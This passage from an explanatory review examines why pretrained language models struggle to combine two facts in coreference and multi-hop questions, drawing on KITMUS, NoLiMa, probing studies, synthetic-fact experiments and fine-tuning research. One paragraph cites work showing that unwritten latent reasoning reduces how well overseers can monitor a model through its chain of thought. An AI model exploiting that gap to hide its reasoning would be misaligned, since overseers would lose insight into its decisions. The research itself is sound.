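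The 94 percent may overstate how well the model combines facts. The words "judge" and "law court" often appear together in text, so BERT could match the pronoun's sentence to the person whose job has the most closely related words. The researchers checked a crude version of this by looking at the 45 percent of real occupations whose name and description share a root, as "firefighter" and "put out fires" do. Scores were no better on those, but the researchers did not test looser associations in the same way. Such matching helps less with an inference like the one from shared parenthood to marriage.

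The next table shows results for the other two versions, with four people and after KITMUS training. "Real words, new job" means a description in ordinary English that fits no existing occupation, such as controlling "the pool of an aircraft".

| Background knowledge | Occupation | Description of the work | BERT4Coref | C2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and stated | real | real | 96 | 9 |
| Stated only | invented | real | 43 | 8 |
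| Stated only | real | real words, new job | 48 | 8 |
| Stated only | invented | real words, new job | 38 | 11 |
| Stated only | real | invented words | 25 | 18 |
| Stated only | invented | invented words | 26 | 18 |

When BERT4Coref already had the background fact stored, adding it to the passage only raised the model's score from 94 to 96 percent, and adding it made C2F do much worse. When the passage was the only source of the fact, BERT4Coref got fewer than half the problems right, and with invented words it did no better than chance.

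In those last problems, a reader needs only to match the strange words and follow two links. For example, if a remaller's work is "socring clatodemnly" and Formica is a remaller, then the person who talks about a career of socring clatodemnly is Formica. BERT4Coref instead answered Nims, who is a mamser. Arodi and colleagues suspect that BERT handles unfamiliar words badly because it breaks them into meaningless pieces. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy was also low when the description was real and only the occupation's name was invented. Training on 5,000 problems instead of 2,000 raised scores only where they had already been above chance.

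So BERT4Coref learned to join a passage fact to a stored fact, but often could not join two passage facts. If stored knowledge were the difficult part, we would expect the opposite. The 96 percent in the stored-and-stated version is also poor evidence that the model read the background sentence, since it could have ignored that sentence and got almost the same score.

### When no word links the question to the passage

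In KITMUS the relevant sentences are only a few lines apart. A long text is harder because the model may need the outside fact just to find the right sentence. Researchers often test long inputs by hiding one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text. The question usually shares words with the needle, so a model can find it by matching them. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the shared words. In one example, the needle is about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model can connect the two only by already knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

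Models that did well on short texts became steadily less accurate as the text grew, and by 32,000 tokens most had lost at least half of their short-text accuracy. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed two steps of outside knowledge than on those that needed one. Models did better with chain of thought or training to reason, but their accuracy still fell with length. It fell much less when the question shared words with the sentence containing the answer.

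A model that identifies the Dresden resident in a short text has stored the fact that the opera house is in Dresden and can combine it with the sentence about the opera house. If it fails on the same question in a long text, the problem is probably that the word "Dresden" doesn't lead it to that sentence among thousands of others. This effect should be weaker in Quoref, whose passages are far shorter.

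NoLiMa was still hard for small models in November 2026. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 36.7 percent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. On another question-answering task, the same model fell only from 86.4 to 77.0 percent over those lengths. Adjusting how the model encodes the positions of words, depending on the question, raised its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5 percent. This adjustment adds no facts about opera houses, so a lack of knowledge did not cause about 20 points of the original shortfall.

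For the strongest models, the question has shifted from whether they find the answer to what they base it on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts NoLiMa to test models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on texts of 10,000 to a million characters. In one problem, Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish. It must also list the lines it based its answer on.

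Their design, much like KITMUS, has three versions. The text leaves the linking fact to the model's stored knowledge, states it in a second sentence elsewhere, or contradicts it in that second sentence. In a separate test, where each question needs two stated facts, every frontier model tested gave the right answer with the right lines at least 98 percent of the time when the text was 10,000 characters long. Models of this class no longer have trouble joining two facts from a short text, which BERT4Coref often could not do.

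When the text stated the linking fact, models often cited only part of the evidence. The gap between how often they answered correctly and how often they did so while citing the right lines widened when the text contradicted what they had stored. Incomplete citation is ambiguous, since a person who already knows what brandade is might not think to cite a sentence about it either. But a model with the right answer may have recalled the linking fact without using the sentence that states it, a possibility KITMUS raised for BERT4Coref.

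## What does pretraining teach about combining facts?

Pretraining gives a network a lot of practice at linking pronouns to names and recalling facts, but much less at combining two facts to reach a third. This may explain why models fail multi-step questions, and the evidence for this explanation is fairly strong for models from 2019 to 2022. In a recent test, models with up to 8 billion parameters, over twenty times as many as RoBERTa-large, did little better than guessing when they had to combine two facts from a few short sentences.

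BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words, and it can use any cue that helps. If the plot about Amos's parents continued "Arieh grieved for his ___", a reader could fill the blank by inferring that Fania was Arieh's wife, but "grieved for his" already makes "wife" a good guess. The inference improves the prediction only where no simpler cue points to the same word, and such blanks are probably uncommon.

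### Coreference links inside BERT

Each BERT layer updates a token's vector using a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. It does this several times in parallel, and each of the parallel units is an attention head. For token *i*, a head computes a query vector *q<sub>i</sub>*, compares it with a key vector *k<sub>j</sub>* for every token *j*, and gives token *j* the weight

α<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>l</sub>*)

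Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested how well each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT resolves coreference by itself. They ran the model on texts from CoNLL-2012, cut to 128 tokens, and recorded which word each head weighted most when it processed a mention. A head was correct if that word was the main word of a correct antecedent. They did not train the model further, so any skill came from pretraining. The table compares the best head with simple rules, in percent correct.

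| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Four hand-written rules in sequence | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| Best BERT head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

BERT's best attention head did nearly as well as the hand-written rules, which check for matching words and then for agreement in number, gender and person. It did well on common nouns, perhaps because it can match synonyms. Choosing the best of 144 heads slightly overstates the result, and the texts were only about a third as long as a typical Quoref passage, so the test leaves out the longest coreference links. Still, BERT had clearly learned something about coreference from word prediction alone.

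Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what a network does. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, notes that pictures of attention often show hand-picked examples and are not definitive evidence. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study of reflexive pronouns such as "herself", in which BERT gave more weight to the correct antecedent but did not always follow the patterns linguists find in natural language.

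Another method is to look for the information in the vectors. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT and trained small classifiers on its vectors. The coreference classifier received only the vectors of two mentions, so any information about how the mentions were related had to be in those vectors already. They then let the classifiers use one more layer at a time and measured the improvement. Information about parts of speech appeared in the lowest layers, followed by grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally coreference.

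The order holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the classifiers at first labelled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after they had identified Toronto as what was "smoked" (beaten), they relabelled it as an organisation (the sports team). BERT can therefore use one conclusion about a sentence to revise another, which is a modest form of combining information.

Coreference information appears in late layers, which could leave too few layers for a question that needs a further step after the coreference link. But Tenney and colleagues caution that finding a pattern in the vectors does not show how the network uses it. They also studied frozen networks, and fine-tuning can change where the information is.

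### More text, a few more points

Huang and colleagues, whose model gave the "Beyoncé" answer, argue that pretrained models learn the background knowledge for coreference but may not learn enough coreference information to answer Quoref questions. They compare this with a psychological account in which human readers first link a pronoun to a likely antecedent and then check that link against the whole text. They think pretraining captures the meanings of words and sentences but does not make a model connect them this way.

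The main evidence is that pretrained models score well below people on Quoref, but that gap has other possible causes. Although supplying coreference links improved results, this adds little support because tagging alone did as well.

Dasigi and colleagues note that XLNet beat BERT on Quoref by only 4.1 points of F1, although it was pretrained on six times as much text. Its lead was larger on SQuAD and RACE, two other reading comprehension tests. They suggest that more pretraining text may not be enough for coreference.

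This is a single comparison between two models that also differ in how they were trained, and later results suggest the opposite. RoBERTa's better pretraining added about eight points, while CorefRoBERTa's changed training objective added less than one. We can't tell from these overall scores whether pretraining helped with the questions that need a further step.

### Learning rules from facts alone

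When a model trained on ordinary text answers correctly, it may have inferred the fact or read it somewhere. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, avoided this ambiguity by pretraining BERT from scratch on invented facts. Each fact was a short string linking a made-up entity to another entity or to a property.

They wrote a separate training corpus for each of six logical rules. Each corpus contained every premise, 90 percent of the conclusions that follow from the premises, and random facts that obey no rule. They tested the model on the other 10 percent of the conclusions by hiding the last item in each. The test input did not include the premises, so the model had to recall them and apply the rule. The table illustrates the rules with real words.

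| Rule | Example | Precision on unseen conclusions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4 |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.3 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2 |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.5 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5 |
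| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

Composition is the only rule that needs two premises. BERT had both premises stored, since it had memorised the training facts almost perfectly (99.98 percent), but it did no better on the conclusions than random guessing among the 5,000 entities, which would be right 0.02 percent of the time. More training did not help.

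The high score for symmetry is misleading. Kassner and colleagues also tested relations that appeared in the corpus only in random facts, and BERT reversed those in close to 100 percent of cases. When they added relations that the training facts showed to run in only one direction, BERT still treated 85 percent of the unseen examples as reversible. Such a model would misread a story about a family, because it would treat motherhood as reversible, like marriage.

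Combining facts became easier when the facts had more structure. In a second version, entities came in groups of ten, and all members of a group had the same relations. For example, every plane might be faster than every car, and every car faster than every bike. The corpus also stated which entities shared a group. Precision on unseen conclusions now peaked at 76 percent.

Kassner and colleagues conclude that BERT can learn two-step rules if the facts have a rich enough structure. But their version with richer structure may not require two steps. Ten planes and ten bikes give 100 conclusions such as "this plane is faster than that bike", and about 90 of them were in the training text. A model could get the rest by analogy with the other planes and bikes, without using any facts about cars.

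The same researchers tested the published BERT and RoBERTa models on real relations. For "shares borders with", the models were consistent in both directions 152 times and inconsistent twice. When comparing the sizes of two countries, they were consistent 54 times and inconsistent 99 times. One model completed sentences about the sun and earth to make each bigger than the other. Wikipedia articles routinely state a country's borders but seldom list the countries smaller than it, so the consistent answers about borders may come from recall rather than inference.

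Another experiment measured recall directly, using a much smaller BERT and more facts than it could store. The network learned about 80 percent of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none of those that appeared fewer than 15 times. But it could learn a fact from a single appearance if the fact fitted a pattern shared by similar entities. If this holds for ordinary text, pretraining should store regularities such as "a child's parents are usually married" well. A model that can't identify Arieh's wife would then more likely be failing to apply the regularity than lacking it.

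The corpora were tiny compared with real pretraining text, and each taught a single rule with few other clues to meaning, so the near-zero score for composition can't be applied directly to the published BERT and RoBERTa models. But it does show that a network can store two facts, train on thousands of examples of how such facts combine, and still not learn to combine them.

### Facts that never appear together

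Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) suggest in *Why think step by step?* that ordinary text might teach so little about combining stored facts because a document usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on a country names the capital but seldom describes the capital's climate, which is on the city's own page. A model asked "What is the climate of France's capital?" may have learned that the capital is Paris and that Paris has an oceanic climate without having trained on any text that mentions France and that climate together.

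Let *A* be the country, *B* its capital and *C* the climate. If *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

P(*C* | *A*) = Σ<sub>*B*</sub> P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*)

Training text lets a model estimate both probabilities on the right well but gives it few chances to estimate the one on the left. A model that writes "Paris" before answering can use the two estimates it has. A model that answers immediately must either have learned the probability on the left directly or compute the sum internally.

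The researchers prove a simple version of this for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, and training shows only neighbouring pairs. Their proof assumes a training objective with an extra term that pulls every estimate towards even odds. If two variables never appear together, the training data does nothing to counteract that term, so the direct estimate stays at even odds. For neighbours, the estimate is a mixture of the true probability and even odds, so chaining these estimates preserves part of the true relationship between distant variables.

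For example, suppose that each variable is 0 or 1 and equals the previous one 90 percent of the time. The first and third then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. If the model's estimate for neighbours is a weighted average of the true probability (weight 0.9) and 0.5 (weight 0.1), it gives them a 0.86 chance of matching. Chaining two of these estimates gives 0.86² + 0.14², or 0.76, which is slightly too low but much closer to 0.82 than the direct estimate of 0.5.

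The proof's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion, since they leave the model no way to learn about pairs it has not seen. A real transformer might combine the two links internally, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They built ten artificial networks, each with 100 two-valued variables, and trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each. In the main condition, each sample contained only a cluster of variables that influence one another. The researchers kept the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs from appearing in the same sample, then had the model predict one from the other.

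The model's predictions were significantly more accurate when it first generated values for other variables, even though it had to choose those variables itself. Generating irrelevant variables did not help. Direct predictions were almost exactly right when the two variables had appeared together in training. Intermediate steps also helped little when every training sample included nearly all the variables.

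The transformers seem to have learned part of the relationship between variables they never saw together, even without writing intermediate steps. If their direct predictions for these pairs had not depended on the known variable, they would have equalled the overall frequency of each value. In the main condition, the mean squared distance from those frequencies was about 0.115 for the direct predictions and 0.134 when the model worked through the ideal intermediate variables. This suggests that a network trained on local text combines stored facts to some extent, and does so more accurately when it writes out the steps.

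The locality argument best fits questions about stored facts, such as the capital of Hamlet's country. Locality alone can't explain why a model would fail on the plot about Arieh and Fania, because the two facts from the passage are in the same phrase, and "mother", "father" and "wife" often occur together in text.

### Three birth years and one question

In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), the prompt contains both facts. It gives the birth years of three people, then pairs each with a new person who shares that year. For instance, Ann was born in 1987, and Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The prompt ends with "Bob was born in the year of", and the model must complete it.

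The names and years are random, so stored facts don't help. The whole task is seven short sentences, or about 100 tokens. The model must go from Bob to Ann and from Ann to 1987 with no intermediate step written down. Guessing among the three years at random gives 33.3 percent accuracy.

Allen-Zhu ran the test on 64 models trained from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Each was trained on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text, hundreds of times more than BERT. Sixteen of the models were transformers, and half of those had extra direct connections between neighbouring tokens. The other 48 were linear models, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. All 64 were base models, meaning they had no further training after pretraining.

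A simpler version of the test gives five people's birth years and asks for one of them. Without extra text, every model tested got at least 99.1 percent right, so the format was not a problem. On the two-step version, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of chance. Those transformers reached about 50 percent, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researcher mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. They still answered at least 99.5 percent of the one-step questions correctly with the same amount of text added.

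With 1,000 questions per test, a score of 50 percent is well above chance, but models could reach it in different ways. A model that joins the two facts in a share *c* of cases and guesses otherwise scores *c* + (1 − *c*)/3, so it would score 50 percent by joining them in a quarter of cases. A model that never joined them but could always rule out one of the three years and guessed between the other two would get the same score.

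To check whether the prompt's wording caused the poor results, Allen-Zhu tried removing the opening instruction and adding three worked examples, but neither changed the scores noticeably. Replacing birth years with other attributes, such as cities or colleges, did not help either.

The same models did well on ordinary benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter transformer with the extra connections averaged 63.6 on ten tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 63.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was trained on about 15 times as much text. These tests mostly measure stored knowledge, so pretraining had made the model good at recall while it could still barely combine information from two sentences. We would expect this if word prediction rewards recall more than combining facts.

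Despite these results, transformers can learn to take two steps. In earlier work with artificial pretraining data that contained many multi-step examples, Allen-Zhu found that transformers with under 100 million parameters, fewer than the smaller BERT has, learned to follow such links almost perfectly. The limiting factor seems to be how often the step is useful in the training text, so Allen-Zhu recommends mixing simple two-step examples into pretraining data early on.

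BERT4Coref seems to fail in the same way on the KITMUS problems with invented words, where it scores at chance. However, a fine-tuned RoBERTa connected Rachel to Henrietta in the wedding plot. That plot has ordinary cues, such as who is standing near whom, that the birth-year prompt lacks. RoBERTa may have used them, or fine-tuning may have taught it something that pretraining had not.

### Does better word prediction improve unwritten reasoning?

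Allen-Zhu suggested that larger models may learn the two-step skill but did not test any. The strongest models of 2026 answer many two-step questions without writing out the steps, and there is direct evidence that pretraining contributes to this ability.

It uses perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next,

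perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p<sub>i</sub>*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies what makes it harder to supervise a model by reading its written reasoning. One factor is the model's ability to reason without writing. The researchers found that this ability improved as the base model's perplexity fell, and also with some changes to the network's design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence on the same question, also reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without chain of thought.

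These findings show that joining facts sometimes helps a network predict words. They fit the view that it helps with only a small share of words, so a network learns to do it late, after it has learned what it can from simpler cues. Allen-Zhu's plain transformers follow this pattern. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 13.7 at 1.3 billion parameters to 11.5 at 3 billion and 9.6 at 8 billion, but only the largest scored clearly above chance on the birth-year test.

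Perplexity does not fully explain whether a model can combine facts. The 8-billion-parameter linear models had perplexities between 9.2 and 9.5, slightly better than the plain transformer's, but they stayed near chance on the two-step test. The largest commercial models also go through other kinds of training after pretraining, which may account for some of their skill.

The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had about 350 million parameters and were trained on far less text than any of Allen-Zhu's models. If the ability to join facts develops late in pretraining, BERT and RoBERTa probably had little of it before fine-tuning on Quoref.

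## Why does fine-tuning on question-answer pairs not supply the missing step?

Fine-tuning on Quoref probably made up for only a little of what pretraining left out, although some of its questions require joining facts. Fine-tuning scores only the final answer, so it rewards any pattern that leads there, and it mostly adjusts abilities the network already has. Quoref also has few questions that need the further step, while experiments on artificial data suggest that a network needs a great many to learn it. Most of the evidence for each of these points comes from tasks other than Quoref.

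### Training scores only the answer

Fine-tuning on extractive questions rewards a model only for giving high probability to the correct first and last words of the answer. On "How does Arieh's wife die?", a model can get a low loss (the error that training reduces) by inferring the marriage and tracing "she" back to Fania, or by returning the last death in the passage. Training strengthens whichever computation produced the right span.

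Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which pattern a model will end up using. They started from a mistake BERT made after fine-tuning on sentence pairs. It classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both sentences contain the same words. In the training data, 90 percent of pairs with this kind of overlap were true implications, but the other 10 percent contradicted that pattern. BERT's vectors also contained the information it needed, since a small classifier can tell from them who did what to whom more than 90 percent of the time.

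Lovering and colleagues call a property that always determines the right label a target feature. A spurious feature often occurs alongside the target feature in training but does not determine the label. They measured how easily a classifier can learn to detect each feature from the network's representations, using a quantity called minimum description length (MDL). They train the classifier on a small block of examples, count the bits needed to encode the labels of the next block given its predictions, add that block to the training data, and repeat. A feature that the classifier picks up quickly costs few bits in total. The measure of interest is then

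relative extractability = MDL(spurious) / MDL(target)

and a value above 1 means that the target feature is the easier one to extract.

The first test used a small network without pretraining, which had to classify sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2, which had a description length of about 400 bits. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1 (about 300 bits), the network learned to ignore the 2 once one training example in a thousand had a 2 without a 1. When the target feature was that the first and last numbers matched (about 398,000 bits), the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted that cue.

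They then fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each of 20 datasets paired a grammatical rule with a surface pattern that the researchers planted. In one, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the pattern was that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples to the pattern at which the model followed the rule almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the rule was to extract relative to the pattern, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier to extract than the pattern, models followed it even without any counterexamples.

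BERT learned each of these rules when no planted pattern competed with it, so the network could represent them. Lovering and colleagues conclude that "fine-tuning may not uncover new features" if pretraining has not already made them easy enough to extract.

In Quoref, the name of the main character is probably easy for a model to extract, while "the person who has a child with Arieh" is probably hard. A model would therefore need many questions on which the name gives the wrong answer before it learned to use the description. Quoref may not have enough of them, since *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* found that shortcuts work on a large part of the dataset. But this extrapolates from results on yes/no grammar judgements, with one planted pattern at a time. Lovering and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not establish that extractability causes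 a model to use a feature.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) adds some evidence about cause by comparing RoBERTa models pretrained on different amounts of text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well, then checked which rule it applied to new sentences. Models could learn to detect a grammatical feature without tending to use it, and they preferred grammatical rules only after abundant pretraining. If that holds for inferences about families, a model could have everything it needs to work out who Arieh's wife is and still not rely on it after fine-tuning.

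*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same tendency in models that learn from rewards, as most recent models do in part, so it is not specific to training on question-answer pairs.

### Near-perfect scores on logic problems

Quoref's shortcuts come partly from crowdworkers' habits and the way Wikipedia describes people, so a more careful dataset might remove them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found that shortcuts also arise in problems whose only natural language is a fixed template.

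Each of Zhang and colleagues' problems lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules (if smart, then evil), and asks whether a further statement about Alice follows. The adjectives' usual meanings don't matter, so a model needs no stored facts. A problem takes zero to six steps, each applying one rule. To show that the smaller BERT can solve such problems, they first set its parameters by hand so that it works through the rules in order. This version got every problem of up to ten steps right.

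They then fine-tuned the ordinary pretrained BERT on 560,000 problems, about 23 times as many as there are questions in Quoref. They generated the problems in two ways. The "rules first" method draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The "answers first" method decides at random which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every possible problem, and the correct procedure for solving them is the same. The table gives accuracy in percent by number of steps, where guessing would get about 50.

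| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned to apply the rules would do equally well on both kinds of problem. A model trained on a mixture of the two scored 95.6 percent on six-step problems from that mixture, but 55.2 percent after the researchers slightly changed the "answers first" method.

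One cue BERT used was the number of rules in a problem. The more rules a problem has, the more statements follow from them, so the answer is more often "true". In the "rules first" data, the answer was "true" for 50 percent of the problems with 38 rules and 93 percent of those with 80. This correlation comes from logic, not from a flaw in the data. To remove the cue for problems with up to 80 rules, Zhang and colleagues generated 5.6 million problems and discarded most of them. BERT's accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems then rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. To remove this cue and two others together, they would have to generate at least 56 problems for every one they kept, and there are many more cues.

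These results are good evidence that a network can be able to represent the right procedure, train on plenty of examples and still not learn it. They are less clear about questions as short as Arieh's, because whether short chains transferred depended on the training data. The "rules first" model scored 96.0 percent on the other kind of problem for up to three steps, while the "answers first" model was near chance at two. A yes/no answer is also easier to guess than a span, so a correct answer to a Quoref question is somewhat better evidence of the right reasoning, and training on Quoref may reward wrong procedures less often.

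### What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Fine-tuning changes some of a network's layers more than others. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared the smaller BERT before and after fine-tuning on SQuAD. At each layer, they computed the similarity between every pair of vectors for 5,000 tokens in both models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that a layer arranges the tokens in the same way as before. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 of 12 and then diverged steeply.

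To test whether the lower layers needed to change, researchers froze them and fine-tuned the rest. The SQuAD score dropped significantly only when three or fewer layers were free to change. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), which covers other tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, also describes the changes to the higher layers as slight.

Merchant and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning destroys what pretraining taught. Like Tenney and colleagues, they trained small classifiers on each model's vectors. The coreference classifier had an F1 of 95.7 on the original BERT and 94.9 after fine-tuning on SQuAD, a difference about as large as that between two fine-tuning runs. The test is not very sensitive, since the same classifier scored 89.6 on a BERT with random parameters. But there is no sign that fine-tuned models fail on coreference because they have lost the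 information. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the model still has it but does not always use it for its answer.

Fine-tuning can change more than the top layers of a network. When Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, it diverged from the original as early as layers 4 and 5. Fine-tuning on SQuAD may have caused only shallow changes because its questions are easy and seldom require combining sentences. Fine-tuning on Quoref may cause deeper changes, but Merchant and colleagues did not test this.

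*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger model, Llama-7B, on a skill closer to coreference. This open model with 7 billion parameters was given statements about seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and asked what one of the boxes contains. It got 66 percent right, compared with 14 percent for guessing among the seven objects. Two versions fine-tuned for arithmetic got 82 percent, although their training had nothing to do with boxes.

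Prakash and colleagues searched Llama-7B for the attention heads that do this task and found a group of 72. Some find the position of the right object in the text and pass it on, and others use that position to retrieve the object. With all other heads disabled, these 72 were as accurate as the whole model. In the arithmetic models, the same heads reached 72 or 73 percent, close to nine tenths of those models' full accuracy. Additional heads that did the same jobs accounted for the rest.

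The researchers then ran Llama-7B but replaced the output of its object-fetching heads with that of the corresponding heads in an arithmetic model. This alone raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy. Fine-tuning had therefore improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. Prakash and colleagues warn that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and none of the three was fine-tuned on reading questions like Quoref's.

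If fine-tuning on Quoref works in the same way, it can improve the further step only where pretraining has already given the model some ability to do it. The KITMUS results fit this idea fairly well. With training, BERT4Coref learned to use what it had stored about occupations, a kind of association that pretraining on ordinary text encourages. It did not learn to join two passage facts written in invented words, and Allen-Zhu's results suggest that pretraining provides little practice at this.

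### How many examples does each hop need?

Training can also build a mechanism from scratch if there are enough examples. Yao, Du and colleagues measured how many examples this takes in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025). They trained the smallest GPT-2, a transformer with 12 layers, from random parameters on invented facts about 500 people, each with 20 relations to other people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training text contained all of these facts plus a random selection of questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", each followed by only the final answer. They tested the model on questions left out of the training text. They also ran a smaller version with 250 people and 10 relations.

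The table shows the number of questions in the smallest training set tried with which the model answered more than 80 percent of the test questions correctly. The design determines the numbers of possible questions.

| Hops | Possible questions, 500 people | Training questions needed | Possible questions, 250 people | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
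| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 500,000 | 80,000 |

The change from failure to success was abrupt. With 500 people, 100,000 three-hop questions gave an accuracy of 4.9 percent and 200,000 gave 94.6. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the number of hops. Three points are few for fitting a curve, and they did not try fewer than 20,000 two-hop questions, so the true need for two hops may be lower. (They also found that the number of layers a model needs grows with the number of hops.)

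A four-hop question can combine 20 relations in 20<sup>4</sup>, or 160,000, ways. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, the number that had been enough for two hops. The model therefore needed more training questions mainly because of the number of possible combinations rather than the length of the chain.

Pretraining did not remove the need for so many training questions. When Yao and colleagues started from the published GPT-2, already pretrained on ordinary text, it again needed 200,000 three-hop and 2 million four-hop questions. Versions with up to 770 million parameters, about twice as many as the larger RoBERTa, showed the same growth in data needed on the smaller dataset. Training on easier questions first reduced the four-hop requirement to 100,000 questions, plus the easier ones.

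Quoref has 19,399 training questions. If about a tenth of them need common sense, as Dasigi and colleagues estimate, that is roughly 1,900 questions. The estimate comes from a small sample, so the number could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,500. The 1,900 figure is a tenth of the number Yao and colleagues used for their two-hop questions with 500 people.

But the comparison is only suggestive. Several differences make Quoref's task easier than the artificial one:

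- Yao and colleagues' facts are arbitrary, and the model has to recall them from its parameters. In Quoref, most of the facts are in the passage.
- Relations in ordinary text follow patterns. A model that has learned that a child's parents are usually married can apply this to every family, whereas nothing about Jennifer's instructor helps with anyone else's.
- The other nine tenths of Quoref also give practice at following links between mentions, which is part of the same chain.

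However, Yao and colleagues' questions all have the same form and draw on 20 relations, while Quoref's common-sense questions draw on knowledge about families, surnames, animals and much else. If the amount of training data needed depends on the number of combinations, 1,900 questions spread over so many kinds of inference may provide only a handful of examples of each.

In the KITMUS experiment, BERT4Coref learned to use its stored facts after training on 2,000 problems, about as many as there are common-sense questions in Quoref. All 2,000 called for the same kind of inference, from a person's work to their occupation. So a couple of thousand examples can be enough to teach a pretrained model one kind of step, but they may well not be enough to teach it to look for missing facts in general.

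### Training on invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) also used made-up facts, but they fine-tuned existing models on them, whereas Kassner and colleagues pretrained one from scratch. Each item linked a fictional person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

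For 450 of the 693 items, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, which was answered once directly and once with the steps written out. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, which gave 68,580 training examples, and then tested the models on the two-hop questions about the 243 items. A model could answer these directly only by joining two facts it had learned from separate documents.

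The researchers tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but they were at chance when they had to answer immediately. The researchers could compute answer probabilities only for the two open models, which assigned about as much probability to the correct city as to a random city from the other answers. So training on the 450 items, each with its two-hop question and answer, had not taught the models a procedure that worked on new people.

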